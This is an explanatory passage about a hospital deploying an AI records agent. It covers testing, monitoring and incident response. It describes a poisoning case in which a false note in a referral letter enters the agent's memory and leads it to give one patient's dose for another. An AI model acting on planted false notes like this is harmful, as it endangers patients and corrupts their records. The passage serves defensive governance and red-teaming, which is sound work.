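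IT security then connects the agent to a test system with synthetic records, as OpenAI recommends for its own plugin. The team tries to delete a record through the agent's account and confirms that the database blocks the attempt. It also plants a false note that patient A's data has moved to patient B's record, and checks whether the agent acts on it. Clinicians compare the agent's answers with the charts. The database administrator restores a backup to a spare system, times the process and confirms that the agent's credentials can't reach the backups.

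At launch, each doctor signs in individually, and software warns the doctor whenever the agent reads the record of a patient not named in the question. IT security reviews the warnings and refused commands. Each week, the governance committee has clinicians check a sample of answers against the charts, including answers that triggered no warning.

Two months later, a referral letter arrives containing a real version of the false note, and the agent saves it. A doctor asks for patient A's last dose, misses the warning and signs a draft containing patient B's dose. A pharmacist notices that the dose doesn't match patient A's prescriptions and reports it.

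IT security suspends the agent and copies its memory and logs before anyone changes them. It then uses the logs to find the referral letter and every answer that relied on the saved note. The governance committee contacts the clinicians who received those answers, and they check whether any patient got the wrong treatment. The doctor corrects patient A's chart with a visible amendment, and the hospital sends the correction to any other provider that received the note. The privacy officer decides whether the hospital must notify patients or a regulator.

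The database administrator doesn't restore the whole patient database, because that would remove genuine entries made since the backup. If the agent had managed to delete prescriptions, the administrator would recover only the missing rows from a separate copy and ask a pharmacist to check them.

IT security repairs the agent's memory separately, either by removing the false note and everything the agent derived from it or by restoring a copy from before the letter arrived. The team then repeats the doctor's question on the test system. The governance committee allows the agent back on the wards only after the agent has answered with patient A's dose and IT security has changed the warning into a block that a doctor must override.
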